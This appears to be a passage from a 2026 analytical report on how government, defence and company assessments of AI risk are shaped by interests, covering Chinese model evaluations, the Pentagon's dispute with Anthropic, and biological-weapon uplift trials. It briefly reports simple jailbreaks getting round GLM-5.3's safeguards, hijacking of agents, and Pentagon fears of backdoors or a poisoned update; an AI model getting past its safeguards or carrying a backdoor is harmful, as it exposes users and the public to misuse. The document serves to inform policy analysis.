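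The same report includes findings that would suit any rival government. On ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, GLM-5.2 never refused, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. CAISI fairly summarised the safeguards as "mixed". NIST's announcements of these four assessments include no statement from Lutnick, the politician whose remarks were the most slanted part of the 2025 release.

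The joint British-American test of Kimi K3 covered only cyberattacks. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, models try to turn 41 recent flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

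Shen points out that the result ran against growing anxiety in Washington about Chinese open models. An official who wanted to sell American AI would have welcomed a large Chinese lag, while one who wanted money for cyber defence or tighter export controls would have preferred a smaller one. The result is easier to check than the motives behind it, because ExploitBench is public and another laboratory can repeat the test once it has the models. However, that laboratory may not get the American models with their safeguards off, as the institutes did.

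The comparison measured the most that each model could do, but safeguards normally keep criminals from using the American models in that form. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks, and Moonshot planned to release its files within days of the test. Among the models attackers can use, Kimi K3 was therefore closer to the top than the gap between 32% and 76% suggests. UK AISI and CAISI also stressed that their simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route to the target, which makes success there weaker evidence about real companies.

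CAISI again became more alarmed as the evidence of danger grew. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that on 17 September CAISI described Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They also found that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude. That comparison favours their employer, Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. CAISI's separate assessment supports their claim that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, but not their claim about Claude.

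The office's instructions visibly affected which countries' models it wrote about and whether it counted party narratives. The evidence that they distorted its scores is much weaker. With ordinary care, readers can use CAISI's figures on how well Chinese models resist hijacking, but the number of reports on Chinese models is not evidence that American ones have fewer faults.

### The Super Intelligence Force

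The *Washington Examiner* reported in October 2026 that President Trump had announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The force is under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the agencies that produce National Intelligence Estimates. Those agencies mainly study foreign states, so the simplest prediction is that the force will emphasise what China might do with AI and pay less attention to faults in American products.

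The task force's early record only partly fits that description. Reuters reported in December that the task force had set a deadline for outside audits of AI companies. The White House said six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month.

Secrecy may matter more than the choice of subject. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, some of which outsiders can repeat. An intelligence agency might learn more about an unreleased Chinese model from intercepted messages than CAISI could from any benchmark, but outsiders could not check its findings, just as they could not check the secret evidence on Iraq in 2002.

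## Defence institutions and the race with China

Armed forces also compare American and Chinese AI, and would do so without an order like CAISI's, because a weapon's value depends on what the other side has. A drug regulator can ask how many patients a medicine will harm, but a general assessing how dangerous a missile is needs to know who owns it and what could stop it.

Fear of blame pushes officers in the same direction. Few politicians would forgive an officer whose side lost a war because it adopted a technology too late, while an accident with an army's own software may kill a few people abroad and stay secret. On the Institute for Security and Technology's security panel, 72% put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats.

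In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy stating that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

The argument for speed compares two expected losses. Fielding an AI system a year early might cut the chance of losing a major war by *x* and raise the chance of a grave malfunction by *y*. If *W* is the harm from losing the war and *M* is the harm from the malfunction, speed is the better choice when *xW* is greater than *yM*. If losing the war would be 1,000 times as bad as the malfunction, a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of defeat would justify a rise of 90 percentage points in the chance of malfunction. This is why the argument is persuasive and so hard to refute. But nobody has measured *x*, and it could be negative, because a system that fails in battle makes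 defeat more likely.

### From the 2021 commission to the House report

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. They called for much more public funding for research and said the armed forces should be ready to use AI by 2025. Some of them worked for companies that sold computing services to the government, so they had a financial interest in these recommendations.

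By 2026 the worry had shifted towards American dependence on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party began a joint investigation in April and published their report in November. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, three American companies that use AI, and consulted AI developers, whose products compete with the Chinese models. The committees found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also found that much of China's apparent progress came from training on the outputs of American models.

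This last finding supports a worry about cheap, dangerous models spreading more than the older fear of China winning a race. A developer who learns by copying a rival's model can follow closely behind, but needs some other source of progress to take the lead.

The two chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about those Chinese telecoms companies in 2012, rural carriers kept buying from them, and Congress later paid for a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. The chairmen present this as an early warning that came true. The programme shows that Congress eventually believed the warning, but not that China had used the equipment to do harm. The chairmen also chose an example that suits them, since other early warnings, such as that of a missile gap in 1960, were wrong.

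Open-weight models pose different risks from telecoms equipment. As the chairmen say, anyone can download one, rename it and build it into other products, which makes it hard to trace. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep running its copy if Beijing later restricts access, so it depends on China mainly for newer versions.

### How far behind is China?

The chairmen write that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their main example is a September report, evidently Anthropic's on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which found that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's own Mythos Preview from five months earlier. Five months is hardly different from six. The important change is that anyone could now download a model with abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release in April.

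In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) argues that officials should ask what a Chinese system can do, because a system that can run a cyberattack on its own is dangerous whether or not an American one is better. He thinks that rankings breed complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. This is a good argument, and following it would have prevented the House chairmen's confusion over six months.

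The lag is still useful for planning. If American developers reach a dangerous ability first and Chinese developers release an open model with it *L* months later, defenders have about *L* months to fix the weaknesses that the first model finds. A lag of eight months would give a hospital or a bank twice as long as a lag of four.

| Body | What it measured | Result | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
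| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | National strength in AI, including talent, research and chips | China could overtake within a decade | More research money; armed forces ready for AI by 2025 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on 16 benchmarks | About eight months behind | No policy attached to the figure |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Two Chinese models on cyber tasks | Four to seven months behind closed models | No policy attached to the figure |
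| CNAS (2026), April | Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads | 1% in late 2024, 30% at the end of 2025 | Stresses how hard it is to audit AI supply chains |
| Remler, June 2026 | What models from seven Chinese developers can do | Already useful for cyberattacks | Public assessments within 72 hours of a model's release; classified testing |
| House Homeland Security Committee and select committee, November 2026 | Adoption by American firms; ability to build cyberattacks | A six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity | An American alternative; penalties for illicit copying |

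These results can all be true, since a model can be eight months behind overall, four months behind at hacking, and popular because it is cheap. But the bodies that made the narrowest measurements recommended the least, and the 2021 commission, which made the broadest claim, asked for the most money.

Remler's own evidence is uneven. He repeats CAISI's ratio for hijacked DeepSeek agents, although he warns against such relative measures elsewhere. He also accuses Western AI researchers of exaggerating the risks of American systems while giving Chinese developers "a free pass". At the time, the researchers could examine American companies' safety frameworks and test their models with their cooperation, so the imbalance may partly reflect access. Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the research on catastrophic AI risk, paid for his report, so he was criticising a field his funder supports.

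### Do race arguments loosen safety standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accept that the United States needs working defences and argue that the race is undermining them. Both work at AI Now, the institute that criticised the British AI institute's military partnership. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then nuclear power, and helped found the formal study of risk. Starr distinguished individual risk, one person's yearly chance of being killed, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. He thought that democracies weigh both, and that armies and autocracies give too much weight to societal risk because they care most about the survival of the state.

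For nuclear power, Starr also suggested an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, and a design target at least a thousand times stricter. Engineers can test a reactor design against these figures, and voters can object to them. Khlaaf and Myers West say that no comparable threshold exists for AI, and that AI companies and safety organisations have instead pointed to China and to human extinction. When the feared loss is national defeat, a few people killed because a target was misidentified seem to matter little. They add that China could attack insecure models in weapons and infrastructure, so lower standards could lose the United States the advantage it was seeking.

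The history weakens their claim that the Cold War left behind a good standard for defence, though it supports their view that races loosen safety. Starr's limits were for civilian power stations. During the same arms race, the American government exposed its own soldiers and the residents of nearby states to fallout from nuclear tests. An explicit threshold can also be lax. Applied to 340 million people, Starr's upper limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year.

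The obvious reply is that China's progress is a real danger, whoever profits from saying so. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) accompanies a study of thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024 as it added AI to its modernisation plans. The House chairmen report that an attacker breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The requests are evidence of what the Chinese military wants but not of what it has, and the bank attacks don't show that Beijing was involved. Still, together they make it hard to dismiss the threat as a sales pitch.

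However, the existence of a real adversary doesn't settle how reliable a weapon must be. Khlaaf and Myers West could agree with everything in the House report and still ask what failure rate the Pentagon will accept. Neither side has compared how long proper safety checks take with how much time the lag allows, which would give them a disagreement they could test.

### Harm from their own systems

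Defence bodies do discuss the dangers of their own AI. The 2021 commissioners warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation, because machines may react to one another faster than people can intervene. They urged the United States to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But they judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could produce safe and lawful autonomous weapons, and saw little evidence that rivals' procedures were as rigorous. A Pentagon directive in force since 2012 requires that such weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what level is appropriate.

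By 2026 the tone had changed. In his January memorandum, Hegseth titled a subsection on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract.

The clearest warning about unreliable targeting that year came from a supplier, Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon in emails that its AI model, Claude, was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also warned that using Claude for mass surveillance could collect more about Americans than its users intended. The warnings went against Anthropic's immediate commercial interest, because it had an agreement worth up to $200 million at stake. But Anthropic also sells itself as the careful AI company, so they may have helped it with other customers. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives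 that their concerns were "understandable", and said that other suppliers had never raised them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Most of the known facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what neither side disputed. The department had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In the autumn of 2025 it asked the company to drop all its limits on use. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

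| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth orders the supply-chain-risk label |
| 2 March | Under Secretary Emil Michael writes a four-page risk memorandum |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
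| 4 March | Michael emails Amodei that they are "very close" to a deal |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the label |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules the California label unlawful |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the other label, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

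There were two cases because Hegseth had used two laws. Lin ruled on one that Congress had passed out of concern about sabotage in military technology. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for criticising the administration. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

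The appeals court in Washington ruled on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the department "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk in continued use of Claude. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department thought necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

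The second label therefore stands, and the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary to define key terms, although Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

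### Threat assessment or bargaining tool?

The best case for the label as a genuine assessment comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier who can withhold or alter vital technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. Some of the record fits this. No commander would want to wait for a company's permission in the middle of an operation, and Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time to seek an exception to a limit.

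Michael went further in his memorandum, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The government later retreated from these claims. It did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the department tests each new version before using it. By the summer the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and their argument rested on distrust of the company, which they said might poison a future update.

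The way officials produced the assessment is worse for the department. Its own regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote this one while he was under secretary for research and was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote it on 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth publicly ordered its conclusion. The records contain no earlier concern that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic held out for its terms and spoke to the press.

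Hegseth's ultimatum is even stronger evidence. On 24 February he threatened that if Anthropic refused his terms, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to treat it as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. Either description of the company could be true, but an official who chooses between them according to how a negotiation goes isn't reporting a finding about its product. Even the appeals judges, including the two who later upheld the label, wrote in April that Anthropic's refusal was the impetus for it, in the order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

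The "very close" email is weaker evidence than it looks. If the danger lay in the contract limits, a new contract would have removed it, so Michael could have feared the limits and still hoped for a deal. But in that case the department could have used the ordinary remedy of buying from someone else. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch, and the company's lawyer made the same point to the appeals court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government's continuing talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model are also ambiguous, since an agency might trust a company to help find software flaws but not to supply a weapon.

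The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they seem, because an official can have a defensible reason for a decision but make it for a different one. The Washington majority asked whether the department had reasonable grounds for concern under one law, and gave it wide latitude on national security. Lin asked, among other things, whether the department's stated grounds were its real ones.

The evidence suggests that the label was mainly a bargaining tool and then a punishment, and that a real but ordinary worry about dependence on suppliers was added afterwards. Hegseth had promised to apply it if Anthropic refused, regardless of what anyone found in the software. The label is therefore good evidence that Anthropic refused, but almost no evidence that Claude is more dangerous than the models the Pentagon kept.

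## Estimates of AI-assisted biological weapons

Researchers have spent several years measuring how much AI might help people make biological weapons, a danger that all five leading AI companies track in their safety frameworks. AI companies, nonprofits, a government laboratory and academics have all published results, and their interests differ. A company gains if its model is found to give little help, because a dangerous model is harder to sell. A nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics gains if the help is large, because alarm helps it win grants. If these interests decide the results, companies should report little help and nonprofits a lot.

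### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI model than without one. To measure it, researchers usually divide volunteers at random into a group that can use only the internet and a group that can also use AI. If a share *p* of the internet group and a share *q* of the AI group succeed, the uplift is either the difference *q* − *p* or the ratio *q*/*p*. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only two percentage points, while a rise from 30% to 60% doubles it and adds 30. The ratio cannot exceed 1/*p*, because at most 100% of the AI group can succeed. If 37% of the internet group succeeds, for example, the largest possible ratio is about 2.7.

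Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use substitutes. Some give AI models written tests and compare their scores with those of experts. Others ask volunteers to plan a hypothetical attack, and specialists grade the plans. A few have had novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against comparing uplift estimates across such different methods.

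In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful test should be realistic, sensitive to changes in a model's ability, specific to the danger and scientifically rigorous. These qualities can conflict. A written exam is cheap and can detect small improvements, but answering questions is very different from making a weapon. A laboratory trial is much more realistic, but it can't detect a moderate improvement if the task is so hard that almost everyone fails.

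### The trials of 2024

The first controlled trials found little uplift from AI. RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US government, asked 15 small teams to plan a biological attack and randomly chose which teams could use AI as well as the internet. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, results did not differ significantly between teams with and without AI (*p* = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. RAND used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the trial may have understated how much help a determined person could get from them.

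OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave the biologists a version that refused fewer requests. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. Anthropic ran a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts in three groups and also found no significant uplift.

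The two companies had an interest in finding no effect, but RAND had no model to sell. In 2023 it received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about both. All three trials were small, though, so they could have missed a real effect, and they tested models that are now long out of date.

### SecureBio's test

In 2025, SecureBio, an American nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, published its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virology. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists who answered questions in their own specialities. By the summer of 2026, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the best models scored about 52%, compared with about 22% for the experts.

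These scores measure what models know, not how much they help anyone. The tests compare models with experts, whereas a trial of uplift needs a comparison group without AI. SecureBio also had an interest in the result, because high scores increase demand for groups that test models. In *2025 in Review* (2026), Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025. They also say they want to move beyond asking whether a model knows biology, so they evidently recognise the limits of such a test.

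The scores mattered because forecasters had tied their estimates to them. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Open Philanthropy has also funded, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's test. Most of the experts thought this was years away, but o3 had reached that level by the time the institute published their answers, so their 1.5% estimate already applied.

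### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had, including filters to block help with biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 needed these safeguards but could no longer rule this out. In its trial, people with access to Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. The ratio was 1.70 for Sonnet 4, a weaker model that Anthropic released without the extra safeguards.

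*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* classifies the statistics from this trial as descriptive, meaning that Anthropic published the ratios without testing whether chance could explain them. The result was therefore a reason for caution but not a precise measurement. Anthropic's reputation for caution gave it some incentive to exaggerate the risk, but the safeguards also had drawbacks for the company, since filters slow down a model and sometimes refuse legitimate biologists. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued a warning without restricting its product.

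Anthropic later made a disclosure that was clearly against its interest. It revealed in its August 2026 risk report that its bioweapon filters had not covered its contractors' conversations with Claude from May 2025 until April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. All four had said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and all four relied on safeguards to justify their releases. Anthropic and OpenAI published reasonable accounts of their safeguards, but Google DeepMind gave almost no information and xAI did not explain what its "filters" were. Readers could therefore check only Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards in any detail.

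### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. The participants attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

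Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

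Other results from the same trial were more favourable to AI. Participants with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and got further through nearly every step. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and AI users came to see AI as less useful during the study.

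An earlier pilot tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, on a simpler task. The five with AI tended to do better, but the group was far too small to show an effect. The government-funded study and the nonprofit's larger one both found some sign that AI helped, but no proof.

Novices did much better when they could do the work at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports trials in which 57 novices answered questions or completed computer-based tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The tasks included SecureBio's virology test, on which AI models already beat experts without human help. A novice could score well by copying a model's answer, which does not work at a laboratory bench.

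### What the forecasters changed

Before the laboratory results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters' were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but the virologists' answers suggest that experts may misjudge what beginners can do.

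The same people estimated the risk that human activity would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was small compared with the disagreement in the first survey, where the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

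Parry and colleagues also asked what a larger effect would mean. If a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, the median outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift would therefore only slightly more than double the risk, partly because the risk as defined also includes laboratory accidents. If a share *s* of the risk comes from people whom AI could help, and AI multiplies their chance of success by *U*, the total risk is multiplied by 1 + *s*(*U* − 1). If *U* is 5, a rise from 0.3% to 0.7% implies that *s* is about a third. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but the formula shows why a large uplift need not mean an equally large rise in risk.

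The institute's first survey, based on a written test, implied that AI had raised the risk fivefold. In its second, a laboratory trial lowered the estimate. The panels differed, but the institute ran both surveys and asked about nearly identical outcomes, so the kind of evidence explains the contrast better than the institute's interests do.

### Why did AI help so little?

Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests overstate how useful AI is to novices, who may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. They accept that their trial may understate what more skilled users could do, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

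Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, blame the models more than the novices. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as successful at a stage that required only a computer, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Twelve people completed the whole task, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Newer models no longer made several of the earlier models' mistakes, so the researchers expect future trials to find greater uplift.

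This expectation suits SecureBio, but the recount is based on records of what participants did. However, the 29 people who chose correctly may also have been the most able, in which case 41% would be too high for everyone else. Only another trial can show whether better advice leads to more success in the lab.

### The newest company and government statements

By 2026 Anthropic already assumed that its strongest models could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. It was also asking whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to make a new kind. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of this second threshold, but called the judgement much less clear than before. It added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026)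 lists a change to the threshold itself among its revisions. Because Anthropic sets the threshold and can change it, outsiders need to compare the old wording with the new.

The latest model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public version has strong biology safeguards and that biomedical organisations can apply for fuller access. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the test results in a blog post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross the second threshold but asks what score would have done so. Without a figure fixed in advance, nobody outside the company can tell whether it based its conclusion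 on the evidence or on its own preferences.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reached the same verdict on the previous model and criticised the method. Anthropic's conclusion may have rested on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The review estimated that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times as many resources as the model, which could make the model look weaker than it is. Its main concern was that Anthropic reported no outside assessment of the biological and chemical risks, although the company had arranged one for other dangers.

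Another developer's trial shows how a conclusion can depend on the choice of comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten participants planned a hypothetical project with a new model, Beam, and ten with the Chinese model Kimi K3. The developer concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the trial could not measure either model's uplift. The developer also acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and that one outlier had a large effect. The trial could at most weakly support a claim that Beam is no worse than Kimi K3.

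Anthropic also reports actual misuse in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) count five cases that could have supported biological weapons, two of them involving research to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that researchers linked to hostile states routinely get around its access controls, but not as evidence of an imminent threat from Claude's help. It also admitted that intentions are hard to establish, since the same research can serve medicine.

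Governments have been less specific. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* quotes the 2026 threat assessment by American intelligence agencies, which warn that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats" and think that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. These passages support Anthropic's claim that capable enemies exist, but they give no estimate of how much AI adds to what those enemies can already do. A state with trained scientists may gain proportionally less from a chatbot than a novice would.

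### Who pays for the research

Critics of the AI safety movement argue that a few philanthropic funders, chiefly Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), pay both for research on catastrophic AI risk and for the policy groups that cite it. Policymakers may then mistake many groups with the same source of money for independent voices. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic.

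According to its published grants, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has funded RAND, SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute, the nonprofits behind the attack-planning trial, the virology test and the forecasts. It also gave $55 million to start CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and paid for the MIT repository of AI risks and Remler's report on Chinese models. Another funder, the Future of Life Institute, paid for the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a policy report on AI and global security that covers biological weapons. The report describes the sceptical view that AI is overhyped, but mostly analyses risk through two views that treat AI as powerful.

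Disclosures in individual papers show only some of the relevant funding. The paper on proportionality has 22 authors, including staff of the EU's AI Office, RAND, METR and Johns Hopkins. One of the 22 acknowledges support from Coefficient Giving. The paper doesn't list RAND's general grants, because journals usually ask what funded the work, not what funds the authors' employers. But a general grant to an institution doesn't show that the funder paid for, or knew of, a particular study.

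The charge fits the nonprofits much better than the field as a whole. OpenAI, Anthropic and Beam's developer ran their own trials, and Los Alamos is a government laboratory. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the large laboratory study was funded by the Forum, which the big AI companies set up, and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, but each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, so both had a voice in whether the public saw the results. Their interests conflicted, which makes it less likely that they jointly suppressed or distorted the findings.

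Defenders of the philanthropists answer that few others would pay, but the evidence for this is mixed. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, which is small for an AI company, and suggests that companies could pool funds or that government institutes could run such trials. It thinks the shortage of skilled staff is a greater obstacle than money. Still, the only government laboratory trial described here had ten participants, so philanthropists have filled a gap that governments left.

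Funded researchers have published results that do little for their funders' cause. In 2024, RAND found no significant difference in viability between biological attack plans made with and without language models. Sentinel Bio helped to pay for a trial whose main result was negative, and Active Site led with that result in its public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The Forecasting Research Institute reported that its panel's estimate of the danger had fallen. These results make it hard to argue that funders buy conclusions, though they can still influence which questions researchers ask.

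Outsiders can also check some of the work. Active Site registered its main comparison before the trial began and its analysis plan before anyone saw which group had done better. Its records were detailed enough for SecureBio and RAND to challenge its explanation. Anthropic's expert trials are harder to check because, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes, they follow no common standard and outsiders cannot replicate them. Openness matters more here than who funds the work, but the people checking it are few and often connected. A senior author on the Active Site trial works at METR, and SecureBio, which reanalysed the trial, designed a test that the trial had called into question.

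### Interest or method?

| Who ran it | Who took part | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning an attack | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Questions on several kinds of weapon | No significant uplift |
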